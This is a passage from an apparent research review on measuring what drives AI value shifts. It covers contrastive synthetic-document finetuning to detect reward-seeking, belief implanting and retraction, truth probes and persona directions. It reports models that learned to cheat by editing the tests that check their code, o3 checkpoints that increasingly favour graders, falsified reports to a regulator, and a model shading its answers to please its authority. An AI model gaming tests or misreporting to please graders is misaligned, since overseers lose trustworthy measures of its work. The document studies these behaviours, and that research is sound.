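*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* prints one randomly chosen document for each authority, and these suggest that the wording differed between authorities. The leadership document is a transcript of a company meeting in which a speaker says the chief executive called double quotes "a commitment to the consistency our users deserve". The grader document is a script for a code review that treats comprehensions as a sign of expertise. A style guide credits the users' favourite style with 72% fewer test failures, and a training manual warns that breaking the EU rule can cost a company 4% of its turnover. All four present their authority's preference as reasonable, so they may well pass a check on valence. But they appeal in turn to shared values, professional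 pride, practical results and fear of a fine, which may not influence a model equally.

Two of the documents also break the rule against describing behaviour. The meeting transcript reports that 94% of the code written by OpenAI's models complies with the leadership's wishes, and a model could simply imitate that compliance. In the code review, an engineer tells a colleague to rewrite working loops as comprehensions because graders reward them. Both are people, not AIs, but changing code to please a grader is the behaviour under study. The first description would bias the result toward the leadership and the second toward the grader. Four documents are too few to show how common such descriptions are across the corpora.

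A direct check would be to swap the writing styles, presenting the grader's preference in the speech about values and the leadership's in the code review, with everything else unchanged. Half the difference between Δ with the original styles and Δ with the swapped styles would then estimate how much the wording contributes to each.

### Models with known loyalties

Nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please, so the team first tested the method on three models they had trained, each to please a known authority. To train each one, they placed gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, in workspaces where users, the grader and the leadership wanted incompatible things, and told it to serve one of them. They kept the cases in which it did so, had it rewrite its reasoning as if it had wanted to please that authority all along, and finetuned a copy of it on the result.

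On 100 short Python problems, contrastive SDF identified all three loyalties correctly. For example, the grader-pleasing model wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them than when users did. The method also worked for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models on three further coding tests, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader on those tests.

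The researchers attribute this exception to the model and give four reasons. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader. Earlier versions of the user-pleasing model often reverted to ranking OpenAI's policies above users' requests. The final version had learned its loyalty least firmly of the three. During development, more varied training data had reduced the preference for the grader.

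The claim that the user-pleasing model learned its loyalty least firmly is doubtful. When asked whom it aimed to please, it named users only 82% of the time, while the other two models named their own authorities 99% and 94% of the time. But in a test of behavior, it sided with users in 72% of cases, and the others sided with their authorities in 67% and 70%. With only 54 cases per model, these rates are practically equal, so it behaved no less loyally than the others.

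A better explanation is that the original model already favored the grader. The user-pleasing model moved toward users on all four tests, but on three of them it didn't move far enough to overcome that initial preference. A change in Δ after further training is therefore better evidence of a change in loyalty than the sign of Δ alone.

A more independent test used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks with reinforcement learning, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their code. The Apollo and OpenAI team had no part in that training and applied its existing documents and settings unchanged. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap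 rose from 2 to 15 points.

These figures fit Redwood's earlier impression that cheating was more entrenched in gpt-oss-120b than in Kimi. The documents also never mention the models' particular tricks. The models had probably learned a general habit of satisfying graders, which then extended to preferences about code style.

These tests also showed that contrastive SDF weakens the loyalties it is meant to measure. After document training, the three purpose-built models sided with their own authority in 37% to 46% of cases, down from 67% to 72%, though they still favoured it about three times as often as either alternative. The gpt-oss-120b cheater no longer edited test files more often than the original model trained on the same documents (2% each), but it still got an impossible test to pass more often (39% against 16%). The researchers list such off-target effects among the method's limits,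 and say they didn't broadly compare the models' behaviour on unrelated prompts before and after training.

### The grader gap across o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from the o3 run. From each checkpoint, the team trained 36 models, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap between the grader and each of its three rivals grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

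The gap between grader and users clearly grew on the short Python problems and in the style of the code written during the promise test. But in a set of coding tasks that involve an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that it had grown was only 17%.

For the average across all 14 evaluations, the paper reports a probability of 1.000 that the gap grew in every pairing that includes the grader. That figure overstates the certainty because it accounts for the limited number of answers but not for chance differences between training runs, and each setting had only one run. The team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the results stayed within 6 points of each other, but any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents. The same calculation gives a 98% probability that the gap also grew between users and EU law, one of the comparison pairs.

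The team also tried stating the two preferences in the prompt, which takes fewer resources. Under this method, models leaned toward the grader at both the early and the late checkpoint, but the lean didn't consistently increase between them. The researchers think models recognise such prompts as tests. In one setup, adding a single line to the prompt turned GPT-5.5 from favouring the grader to slightly opposing it, which shows that the method can be fragile. But one of their arguments against the method is that it doesn't show the increase they expected. Since they used that expectation to reject this measure, they can't also count it as independent support for the other.

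### Can a constant bias produce a growing gap?

The researchers accept that differences in believability, valence or other features of the documents could favour one authority. They reply that such confounders can't explain changes between checkpoints, presumably because every checkpoint trained on the same documents. In the notation used above, the change is

Δ(late) − Δ(early) = 2[(g − d)(late) − (g − d)(early)] − 2[e(late) − e(early)].

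The reply is correct if e is the same at both checkpoints, because the last term is then zero. But e is the effect of the wording on a model, and that effect can grow even if the wording stays the same.

Suppose a model gives equal weight to the grader and its rival, but the documents happen to argue the grader's case better than the rival's, by 0.4. If the early checkpoint responds to documents at half strength, its grader gap is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the late checkpoint responds at double strength, its gap is 1.6. The gap has quadrupled, although the model still gives the two equal weight.

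A late checkpoint could respond much more strongly to all the documents even though the other pairs changed little. If the preferences of users and EU law affect a model about equally, doubling both effects still leaves the gap between them near zero. The stronger response would show only in pairs where one authority already had more effect than the other.

Some evidence suggests that the late checkpoint did respond more. On ten of the evaluations, the team compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning. Among the longest, the share that mentioned what the documents taught rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one.

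To check whether this explained the result, the researchers kept only the answers whose reasoning correctly recalled an authority's preference and didn't confuse the authorities. The grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each of the three pairings. This is the best support for their reply, but it rests on few early answers because the filter removed at least 98.9% of them on those ten evaluations. Two models can also recall the same fact but give it different weight.

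The team considered whether the late checkpoint had come to find the grader's documents more believable than the other authorities'. They asked both checkpoints to rate the realism of 300 documents per authority. The late checkpoint rated all four authorities' documents slightly lower than the other checkpoint did and ranked the authorities in the same order, which counts against the idea. The researchers call this weak evidence, since a model's rating of a document in its prompt may not reflect how it learns from the document in training.

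They also suggest an experiment, not yet run, that would set the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide. The late checkpoint may side with the grader because reinforcement learning on code made the model more attentive to anything connected with programming, and a grader is closer to programming than company leaders or EU law are. If the checkpoint still sided with the grader over PEP 8, this explanation would be much less likely.

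The team's definition of reward-seeking resolves part of the worry. If reinforcement learning made the model think about graders more often, and it follows their preferences more as a result, then its behaviour does depend more on its beliefs about graders, which counts as more reward-seeking. A growing response to incidental wording would be an error, but running the test with swapped writing styles at both checkpoints would detect it.

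The honesty result is less well controlled. It involved only one pair of authorities, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, so no comparison pair shows how much gaps change in general. The documents also describe agents that either break a rule in secret or admit failure when something blocks their task, which is close to the situation in the test. Finally, honesty is not a neutral subject, unlike a preference for double quotes. In one answer, the late checkpoint recalled a passage in which the leadership treats lying as "a categorical quality failure".

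Even so, wording is unlikely to explain the whole increase from 0.75 to 4.2. To do so, its effect would have to shift by about 1.7 in the grader's favour between the two checkpoints, more than a fivefold change in the odds. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. However, each rate comes from a single training run, so repeating the runs would be the most useful next step.

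### When the gap is small

A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one, because the model may not favour the grader, or it may have learned the grader's preference without recalling it during the task. Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote error-handling code in the promise test, whatever the documents said the authorities wanted, and only about 1% of its answers mentioned the preferences it had learned about error handling. The team needed many rounds of adjustment to get reliable results, and warns that a null result on a new model could just mean that the recipe doesn't suit that model. For the same reason, the early checkpoint's 0.75 may understate how strongly it favoured the grader.

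Asking the model what it learned is not a fully reliable test, because its goal of pleasing one authority can affect its answers. In one run, the leadership-pleasing model learned from documents that EU law prefers comprehensions and the leadership prefers loops. When asked what EU law prefers, it answered correctly only 27% of the time. When trained on only the EU documents, it answered correctly every time. The team examined 312 answers from the model trained on both sets. In 18% of them, it recalled both preferences but gave the leadership's, after reasoning about what the leadership would want it to answer. A researcher who relied on the 27% figure would conclude that the documents had failed to teach the model EU law's preference.

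### Responding to a belief and being changed by one

The two late copies in the honesty experiment came from the same checkpoint. If that checkpoint already aimed for the grader's approval, each copy did what it believed would get approval, which meant breaking the promise in one case and keeping it in the other. Their behavior differed by 78 points, although they may have had the same aim. In the fish example, this would be like changing p, the credence that fish feel pain, while w, the weight given to suffering, stays the same.

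Contrastive SDF therefore measures how strongly an existing disposition responds to a belief. It doesn't show whether a belief can change the disposition, because it assumes that the documents don't change it. Any change they caused would be a source of error, like the weakened loyalties in the validation tests. The model's disposition probably changed between the early and late checkpoints, but reinforcement learning caused that change, and the documents only helped reveal it.

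A change in a model's beliefs can look like a change in its values. Suppose one copy of a model learns from documents that the grader rewards advice that protects fish and that users want the cheapest catch, while another learns that the grader rewards finding the cheapest catch and that users want to protect fish. If only the first copy protects fish, the model is following the grader's preferences, and neither copy need care about fish. A researcher who tested only the first copy might conclude that the documents had made it compassionate.

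Researchers could still use the gap to study whether a belief changes a disposition, by training the belief first and measuring the gap afterwards. They would train one copy of the model on documents reporting that graders often make mistakes, and another on documents reporting that they are nearly always right. Both copies would then go through the same contrastive SDF about coding style. A smaller grader gap in the first copy would suggest that a belief about graders had changed how much weight the model gives to their preferences. However, the model's preference for good code might be unchanged, and it might only have stopped treating the grader as a guide to good code. The test would therefore also need a choice like quotation marks, where no style is better than the other. Two rounds of document training would also weaken the original disposition further, and the comparison would be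 fair only if it weakened equally in both copies.

The choice of belief matters too. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that documents could predictably steer what a model learned from later training when they added a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an existing one. A model that has just been through reinforcement learning may already have a firm belief about whether graders make mistakes, so researchers should measure that belief before trying to change it.

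## Checking the belief and then withdrawing it

A model's answer to whether fish feel pain may not show what its choices depend on. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct comparisons, the models rated the false capital more likely than the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time. Each model then played a guessing game with eight cards, each naming a city. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cards contained the capital, and a fixed rule picked a card based on its answers. Compared with matched training on true statements, training on false statements raised the rate of choosing the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

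Part of this gap comes from the game, because the rule can correct a single wrong answer. But the smallest model had also learned to recite the falsehood far more reliably than to use it. On single questions that distinguished the two capitals, its answers fit the false one on only 42% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained copies.

A null result is therefore uninformative if the model only recites the claim. To check whether it also uses the claim, researchers need a task that depends on the claim but has no moral content, such as estimating how much anaesthetic aquarium vets buy each year. If training raises that estimate but doesn't change how the model treats fish, the null result is informative.

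### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues call a belief deep if it affects answers to distantly related questions, survives challenge, and is represented inside the model similarly to genuine knowledge. The table shows how they tested each property and how a study of fish pain could test it.

| Property | Their tests | Fish version |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Practical tasks, questions about consequences, and rough estimates of quantities several steps removed from the claim | Estimate how much anaesthetic aquarium vets buy |
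| Robustness | A warning that the model's training included something false, a request to criticise a text stating the claim, and a four-turn debate with an opposing model | Have a second model dispute the cod trial |
| Internal representation | Truth probes applied to the implanted claim | Probe "An injured cod rubs its lip less after a painkiller" |

Researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, in four groups: events after the model's knowledge cutoff, events before it, subtle technical errors, and claims that contradict basic knowledge. Models trained on documents used most of the claims in tasks and estimates, and kept them when challenged. Models that had only read a claim in their prompt also used it widely, but often gave it up when challenged. A method that edits the weights associated with a fact did poorly throughout.

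More reasoning made little difference. When a Qwen model reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, it changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. Belief in egregious claims was less robust. Models that used such a claim to solve problems could often identify it as false when asked to criticise it.

Researchers can partly predict this brittleness from the probability the untrained model gave the false answer, which explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests. Plausible claims are therefore easier to implant, but a model that already half believes a claim has less room to change. The best claim for a value experiment is probably one that the model doubts but doesn't find absurd.

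When scoring belief, Slocum and colleagues discarded answers that didn't clearly favour either version of the facts. On questions about events after the cutoff, the untrained model declined to answer about half the time and the trained one about a fifth of the time, so the two belief rates come from different sets of answers. An attribution study should also report refusal rates, since a fall in refusals can look like a rise in belief.

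### What the probes can tell us

The standard truth probe, one of two versions, was trained on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. If it rates the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, Slocum and colleagues count that as evidence of belief. For most claims, it did so both in models trained on documents and in models given the claim in a prompt. But the prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged, so passing this probe isn't enough to establish a deep belief.

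For the stricter version, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on all topics but one, then tested it on the remaining topic. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events just before it. However, a probe that picks out an implanted claim may be detecting how the model learned the claim rather than disbelief. This probe seems to have relied partly on the surprised tone of the synthetic documents.

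The forum post *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training on false facts makes true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe. Researchers should therefore check that the probe still works on ordinary statements in the trained model before applying it to the implanted claim.

Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they point towards. They counted how often words like "false" and "mistaken" appeared while the model answered. A model trained on documents about one false claim showed few such words for that claim but many for false claims it hadn't been trained on. The count is useful when a model may be outputting a claim it represents as untrue, although a low count could also mean that the model isn't evaluating the claim at all.

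Another check tests whether the model is only pretending to believe a claim. When Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend a claim was true, it maintained the claim well under direct questions but poorly once they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning. They also set up situations in which repeating the falsehood would cause real harm. In these, the pretending model dropped the falsehood much more often than the trained model did, for subtle claims and events before the cutoff. The harm test suits facts about baking better than a study of values, because a model may also answer differently if training has changed how much weight it gives to avoiding harm.

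### Belief questions without a verdict

The question "Do trawlers make fish suffer needlessly?" is a poor test of belief. A model that has picked up an indignant tone may answer yes without having learned anything about pain, and the researcher would record its attitude as a belief. That belief would then seem to explain the shift in the model's values, when both measurements partly reflect the same attitude.

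Researchers should test the belief by asking whether an injured cod rubs its lip less after a painkiller, because the answer depends on the implanted claim and doesn't praise or blame anyone. They should also ask about flattering claims about fish that are not in the documents, such as whether cod can recognise individual divers. If the model's credence in those rises too, it has probably become inclined to accept any claim that makes fish seem more deserving of concern.

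The same rule applies to tests of whether the model uses the belief. Asking it to advise a trawler crew about stunning its catch would measure the value under study. A question about buying the vets' anaesthetic is better because the answer doesn't depend on whether the model wants to protect fish. The belief and value questions also belong in separate conversations, since a model that has just affirmed that cod feel pain may give more weight to pain in its next answer.

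Researchers should record the model's credence as well as its yes-or-no answer. In Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model, after a lower dose of false training, some facts still passed the direct test because the model rated the true capital slightly more likely than the false one, yet those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one. A model can give the right answer after losing most of its confidence in it. After a retraction, too, a model may answer "no, fish don't feel pain" while its credence that they do is 45%.

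### Taking the claim back in conversation

Once researchers have confirmed that the model holds the belief, they can try to remove it and see whether the value shift disappears too. The quickest way is to tell the model that the cod trial was fabricated and repeat the value questions. If the belief sustains the shift, the shift should shrink as the belief weakens.

A bare retraction often does little, even when the false claim comes from the same conversation. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven open models on two sets of factual questions, making 14 combinations. A simulated user pressed a wrong answer over several turns and then withdrew it. Retractions, stronger instructions to disregard the claim, and requests to verify the answer each restored normal behaviour in only 2 or 3 of the 14 combinations. Deleting the earlier conversation restored it in all 14. Keeping the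 conversation but adding trusted evidence for the right answer raised accuracy from 37% to 93%.

Researchers can't delete what a model learned from documents the way they can delete a conversation, so a retraction should include new evidence. "A larger trial found that injured cod rub their lips just as much after a painkiller" is likely to work better than "ignore what you learned about cod". Slocum and colleagues found that telling trained models to scrutinise their beliefs had little effect, while a web search result that contradicted the claim substantially weakened belief.

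But search results had a similar effect in the other direction. When a result supported the falsehood, the untrained model often accepted it, although it had previously held the correct belief. A large fall in stated belief may therefore show only that models defer to an authoritative page.

Obedience can distort either measurement. A model may repeat the user's claim that fish feel no pain while still relying on fish pain when it estimates anaesthetic sales. Its stated belief would then weaken more than the belief that guides its choices. Or it may take the retraction as a sign that the user is tired of hearing about fish welfare and tone down its answers to please them. In that case, the value shift would shrink for a reason unrelated to the belief.

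Researchers can test for the first problem by repeating the indirect belief questions after the retraction. They can test for the second by varying who delivers the retraction. One version could come from a marine biologist who campaigns for fish and another from a trawler company, with the same evidence in both. If the model's belief falls equally in both cases but its values shift back further when the retraction comes from the company, the model is probably tailoring its answers to the speaker.

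The conversation itself can also change a model's values. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in 40.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%. A long argument about fish pain could therefore shift a model's choices even if its belief did not change. Researchers should keep the retraction short and give the same retraction to a copy trained on a comparison corpus. They should also give the original model an unrelated correction of the same length, in a separate conversation.

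### Fixing the premise or making it irrelevant

The earlier fish example held the belief fixed by stipulating in the prompt whether the fish can feel pain. Even if the trained model accepts the stipulation, it may treat the scenario as a puzzle and apply a rule that it wouldn't follow in a real decision.

Researchers can instead choose a task in which the belief can't matter. Suppose a museum is deciding whether children may handle its fossil fish. The model's beliefs about pain in living fish shouldn't affect its answer, so if the trained copy is more protective of the fossils, it has probably learned an attitude or rule about anything fishy. However, a belief may still matter in a task where it seems irrelevant. For example, frozen fillets come from fish that are already dead, but a model choosing between two brands could reason that buying them increases demand for trawling. Reading the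 model's explanations helps researchers spot such reasoning, though the explanations may leave out what influenced the model.

### Giving an untrained model the same fact

Another comparison puts the claim in the prompt of a model that wasn't trained on the documents. If a prompt saying that fish feel pain shifts this model's score by 8 points and document training shifts another copy's score by 20, the extra 12 points could have come from the documents' tone. But the two shifts are comparable only if the prompted model believes the claim as strongly as the trained one does.

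A model usually doesn't believe a claim just because the claim is in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts inside a tag in Qwen3-8B's prompt without finetuning it. When the model went along with a fact, it almost always cited the prompt as the source. On simple questions, it acted on the fact without mentioning the source only 9% of the time. A model that treats a claim this way may barely change its values because it doesn't believe the claim, or may change them a lot because it reads the claim as an instruction.

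To fix this, they trained one model on documents about many different facts, with each document's fact in the tag before it, and then put a new fact in the tag. The rate at which the model used the new fact as its own knowledge rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model gave up facts supplied this way more readily under pressure than a model trained on documents about the specific fact.

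This method could be very useful for separating the two routes, although Sutradhar and Roger didn't design it for that. Researchers could turn the belief that fish feel pain on and off in one set of weights without ever training the model on documents about fish, so the tone of such documents couldn't explain a difference in values between the two settings. The tag might still bring out the style of the documents that followed it in training, so researchers should also try it with facts unrelated to welfare.

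Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believes facts about its own situation, since it might still be acting on them only because the prompt told it to. They also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for not citing the tag. This raised several scores, but it could have taught the model to hide the source rather than believe the fact.

### Training the claim away

Further training on new documents can weaken a belief when a message fails to. These documents need as much care as the original ones. A corpus that calls the fish-pain research a disgraceful hoax would introduce blame, and one that keeps denying that fish feel pain could, through negation neglect, reinforce the belief that they do. It is safer to describe trials in which the painkiller made no difference.

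Training on unrelated text may not remove a false belief. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, 2,048 further training steps on text that left out the affected countries raised the number of false answers from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the right answers, but in one version of the experiment the model could no longer play the game. It preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance. Truthfully trained copies that went through the same correction picked the right card 88.4% of the time.

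The corrected model's answers had become close to random. It chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the old falsehood wasn't causing these errors. A value shift that remains after a correction could likewise be damage from two rounds of training rather than a lasting change in values. The result came from a single model trained on bare sentences, and most of the model's ability survived when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones. Still, the result is a good reason to repeat the tests for random answering after the correction.

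Tian and Rizoiu separated the effect of correction from that of extra training by using four copies. The same design works for values:

effect of withdrawal = (V_fish,correction − V_fish,web) − (V_control,correction − V_control,web).

V is the share of questions on which a copy protects fish. The first part of each subscript gives the copy's original training, and the second gives its further training, on either the correction or an equal amount of web text. Suppose the fish copy scores 34 after the correction and 39 after web text, while the control scores 18 and 20. The effect is (34 − 39) − (18 − 20) = −3. The correction lowered the fish copy's score by 5 points, but the control's 2-point drop shows that 2 of those points would have been lost even without a belief to withdraw.

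A correction can also remove a detail but leave the general claim in place. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Fifteen of the models' 36 answers repeated the claim of arson arrests, and only 7 of those included the figure 183. As training went on, the figure nearly disappeared from the models' answers, but decisions that depended on the number being large didn't improve. Similarly, retracting the cod trial could leave the impression that science has shown fishing to be cruel. The belief questions after a retraction should therefore cover the general claim as well as the details.

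### Dividing a 20-point shift

Suppose that a model's credence in fish pain rises from 10% to 90% after document training, and the share of questions in which it protects fish rises from 20% to 40%. After a retraction, the credence is 30% and the share is 34%, so 14 of the 20 points remain. If values respond to belief in a straight line, then

change in values per point of belief = (40 − 34) / (90 − 30) = 0.1

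belief route = 0.1 × (90 − 10) = 8 points

direct route = 20 − 8 = 12 points.

We can also compare how much of each increase remained, which was 25% for the belief and 70% for the values. If the values depended only on the belief, and did so linearly, the two percentages would match. *Layered Mutability* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio for an AI agent that works from a written description of itself. Editing the description raised the strength of a trait from 2.0 to 7.0, and restoring the original text lowered it only to 5.4. The share of the increase that remained was therefore (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

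The division into 8 and 12 looks precise, but very different explanations fit the same measurements.

| What happened | Belief route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Values follow belief in a straight line | 8 | 12 |
| The model says 30% after the retraction but acts on 60% | 16 | 4 |
| Half of the 6-point fall was an attempt to please the user | 4 | 16 |
| Belief affects values only above 30% | 6 | 14 |
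| Belief affects values most between 10% and 30% | Up to 20 | As little as 0 |

The last two rows result from how the score changes with credence, which researchers can partly control. In the earlier toy example, the model spares fish if its weight on suffering times its credence (w × p) exceeds the cost. With w at 10, raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the highest cost it will accept from 1 to 9. If most test questions have costs between 1 and 3, a retraction that leaves p at 0.3 will hardly change the score, even though belief caused the whole shift. If the costs are spread evenly between 1 and 9, the score will change linearly with p.

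The estimate is also noisy. If the scores before and after the retraction each have an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the 6-point fall is about 2.8. Scaling that fall from a 60-point change in belief to an 80-point change gives a standard error of about 3.8 for the belief route. Its 95% interval then runs from under 1 point to about 15, before allowing for any of the problems in the table. A retraction strong enough to return the belief to 10% would help, because it would remove the need to extrapolate.

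### Why mediation analysis struggles here

Mediation analysis is the general method for splitting an effect into the two routes defined earlier. The usual version fits an equation such as

V = a + τd + βb,

where d is 1 for copies trained on the corpus and 0 for the rest, b is measured belief, τ is the direct route and β is the effect of each point of belief. Multiplying β by the average rise in belief gives the belief route.

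This works only under strong assumptions. Nothing else can influence both which corpus a copy gets and how it turns out, and random assignment ensures this. Among copies that get the same corpus, nothing else can influence both belief and values. The equation must also have the correct form, and this one has no term for an interaction between belief and wording. Finally, b must measure the belief that the model acts on.

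The second assumption is the hardest to defend, because a single training run teaches both the claim and the tone, and copies that absorb more of one may absorb more of the other. β would then include some of the tone's effect. Adding a measure of tone to the equation doesn't fully solve this, because tone is itself a result of the training and may be a cause of belief, an effect of it, or both.

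A retraction helps because it changes the belief separately, after the documents have had their effect. Statisticians call a treatment used this way an instrument, and the standard calculation divides the change in values by the change in belief. This requires a new assumption, that the retraction affects values only through belief. The varied speakers and the unrelated correction are ways of testing that assumption.

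A complete retraction would nearly reproduce the unobservable condition described earlier, in which a model trains on the documents without changing its belief. The difference is that this model used to believe the claim. If believing in fish pain made the model care more about all suffering, that concern might outlast the belief. The calculation would then count the concern as an effect of the direct route, even though the belief caused it.

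A value shift that disappears with the belief is good evidence for the belief route if the checks for obedience find none. A shift that remains doesn't rule that route out, and the crossed design from the section on comparison corpora can help in that case. If plain documents about fish pain produce a shift that survives the retraction, and equally plain documents without the claim produce no shift, the belief probably started the change even though it no longer sustains it.

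### Measuring a change of persona

Researchers can use persona directions to look for one rival explanation inside the model. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that character traits can correspond to directions in a model's activations, and that training can shift a model along them. Lu and colleagues used similar methods to map whole characters. They had three models play 275 roles, such as a jester and an oracle, and answer 240 questions in each. For each role, they averaged the activations across the answers that stayed in character.

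The Assistant Axis is the average activation in the model's normal character minus the average across the roles. Lu and colleagues steered the models along this axis to show that it affects behaviour. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim another identity. Keeping the activations within a normal range reduced harmful and bizarre answers without making the models less capable.

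A more specific direction would be better for the fish experiment. Researchers could average the original model's activations while it answers questions as an animal campaigner, then subtract its average activations when it answers as the normal assistant. They could then measure how far the trained copy has moved in that direction on questions unrelated to fish. They should also run this test on a copy trained on a comparison corpus, since training on any large set of documents may move a model somewhat.

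Movement towards the campaigner shows that the model's persona changed, but not that the change affected its choices. To find out, researchers have to cancel the movement and repeat the tests. If this removes 12 of the 20 points of value shift and leaves the belief at 90%, the persona probably accounts for much of the shift. But learning that fish feel pain may itself have made the model act like a campaigner. Comparing copies trained on plain and loaded documents would help to show where the persona came from.

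If cancelling the movement changes nothing, that is weaker evidence against a persona effect, as it was when Kumar and colleagues capped persona drift. On ordinary conversations, the main directions of persona variation accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the three models' activations. A change of character may also involve directions that the chosen roles missed.

### Traces of the documents

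A more open-ended method is to look for whatever training left behind. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran each finetuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens and translated it into words. Adding the difference back into the finetuned model made it write text resembling its training documents.

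The study covered 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. An AI agent that could see the traces and ask each model five questions identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the traces did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. For a model trained on false baking tips, the traces included the words "culinary" and "masterful".

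"Masterful" suggests how this could help with attribution. The traces reflect what the training documents have in common, which may include an attitude. If the fish model's traces include "cruel" and "shameful" as well as "cod", the documents probably expressed a judgement that the audit missed. Subtracting the activations of a copy trained on the opposite claim, instead of the original model's, should remove most of the shared fish vocabulary and make such words easier to see.

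Traces are better grounds for suspicion than evidence of the cause. They show what the model is inclined to think about, and "cruel" could appear because the model inferred that trawling is cruel after learning that fish feel pain. To find out whether a trace matters, researchers would have to remove it from the activations and measure belief and values again. Minder and colleagues removed traces, but they measured how well the models predicted text. Removal made all three models they tested worse at predicting their training documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the traces are partly a form of overfitting.

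The absence of traces is harder to interpret. When Minder and colleagues mixed in as much web text as synthetic text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject, yet models still learned the false facts, though less firmly in some cases. Researchers running attribution studies have good reason to use this mixture, so their models may have learned the documents' attitude even if no readable trace of it remains.

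## Judging published claims

A reader of a finished paper can't retrain the model, but can work out which explanations the design leaves open. Six questions cover most of this:

1. What did the training text say? A sample document and the generator's prompt are better evidence than the paper's summary of the claim.
2. Who wrote it, and did the same model also train on it or grade the results?
3. Which comparison corpora did the researchers use?
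4. How did they verify the belief, and did the model use it in a task with no moral content?
5. Did they test values on questions where the claim is irrelevant? A shift there points to something other than the belief.
6. When they withdrew the belief, did the values move back?

Some of these questions matter more than others. If the training text describes the value under test, good answers to the other five can't show that a belief about the world changed that value. If a study never withdraws the belief, its conclusion is less certain but may still be right.

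Documents that a paper calls "factual" may still train a value directly. The generator prompt that Tang and colleagues used for their bear-loving teachers described the corpus as a study of "factual world-beliefs", in this case the belief that people widely regard bears as the most beloved animal. A survey could check that belief, but thousands of documents that take it for granted also amount to praise for bears. This didn't harm their study, because they wanted teachers that preferred bears, but a study of belief change could not use such documents.

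The choice of baseline can also create an effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model finetuned only on correct advice refused harmful requests 19 points less often than the untouched model. The drop was 31 points for a Qwen model answering without reasoning. The paper therefore compares models finetuned on risky financial advice with models finetuned on prudent advice. In that comparison, risky advice raised self-interest by 41 points in Llama and by 6 in Qwen with reasoning. The Qwen increase disappeared when the analysis excluded replies that took no position.

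### Facts about farming, opinions about politics

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares implanted facts with stated opinions. One group of models was trained on liberal or conservative conversations, and another on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis.

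The political training had less effect on questions further from its subject, but it still changed behaviour on a gender-bias task. The documents changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions but not loosely related ones, and they didn't change behaviour on downstream tasks. The paper concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts.

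This is useful evidence against the idea that any document about suffering will make a model kinder. But the two kinds of training differed in subject as well as format. Political outlook and attitudes to gender are correlated in ordinary text, so training on political conversations can easily affect a gender-bias task. Facts about overdiagnosis may have no such connection to the tasks used to test their effect. A fairer comparison would add documents that state political facts and conversations in which people give their opinions on factory farming, and would test all the models on the same tasks.

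Sentiment is also a poor measure of belief, because it may reflect only the documents' tone. The word "overdiagnosis", for example, already implies that doctors made a mistake, so it is hard to write a neutral document on the subject.

The null result on tasks could also mean that the models had only learned to recite the facts. Unless a test rules that out, the paper supports a claim only about these documents and tasks, and leaves open whether a well-established belief can change a value.

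### Models that claim to be conscious

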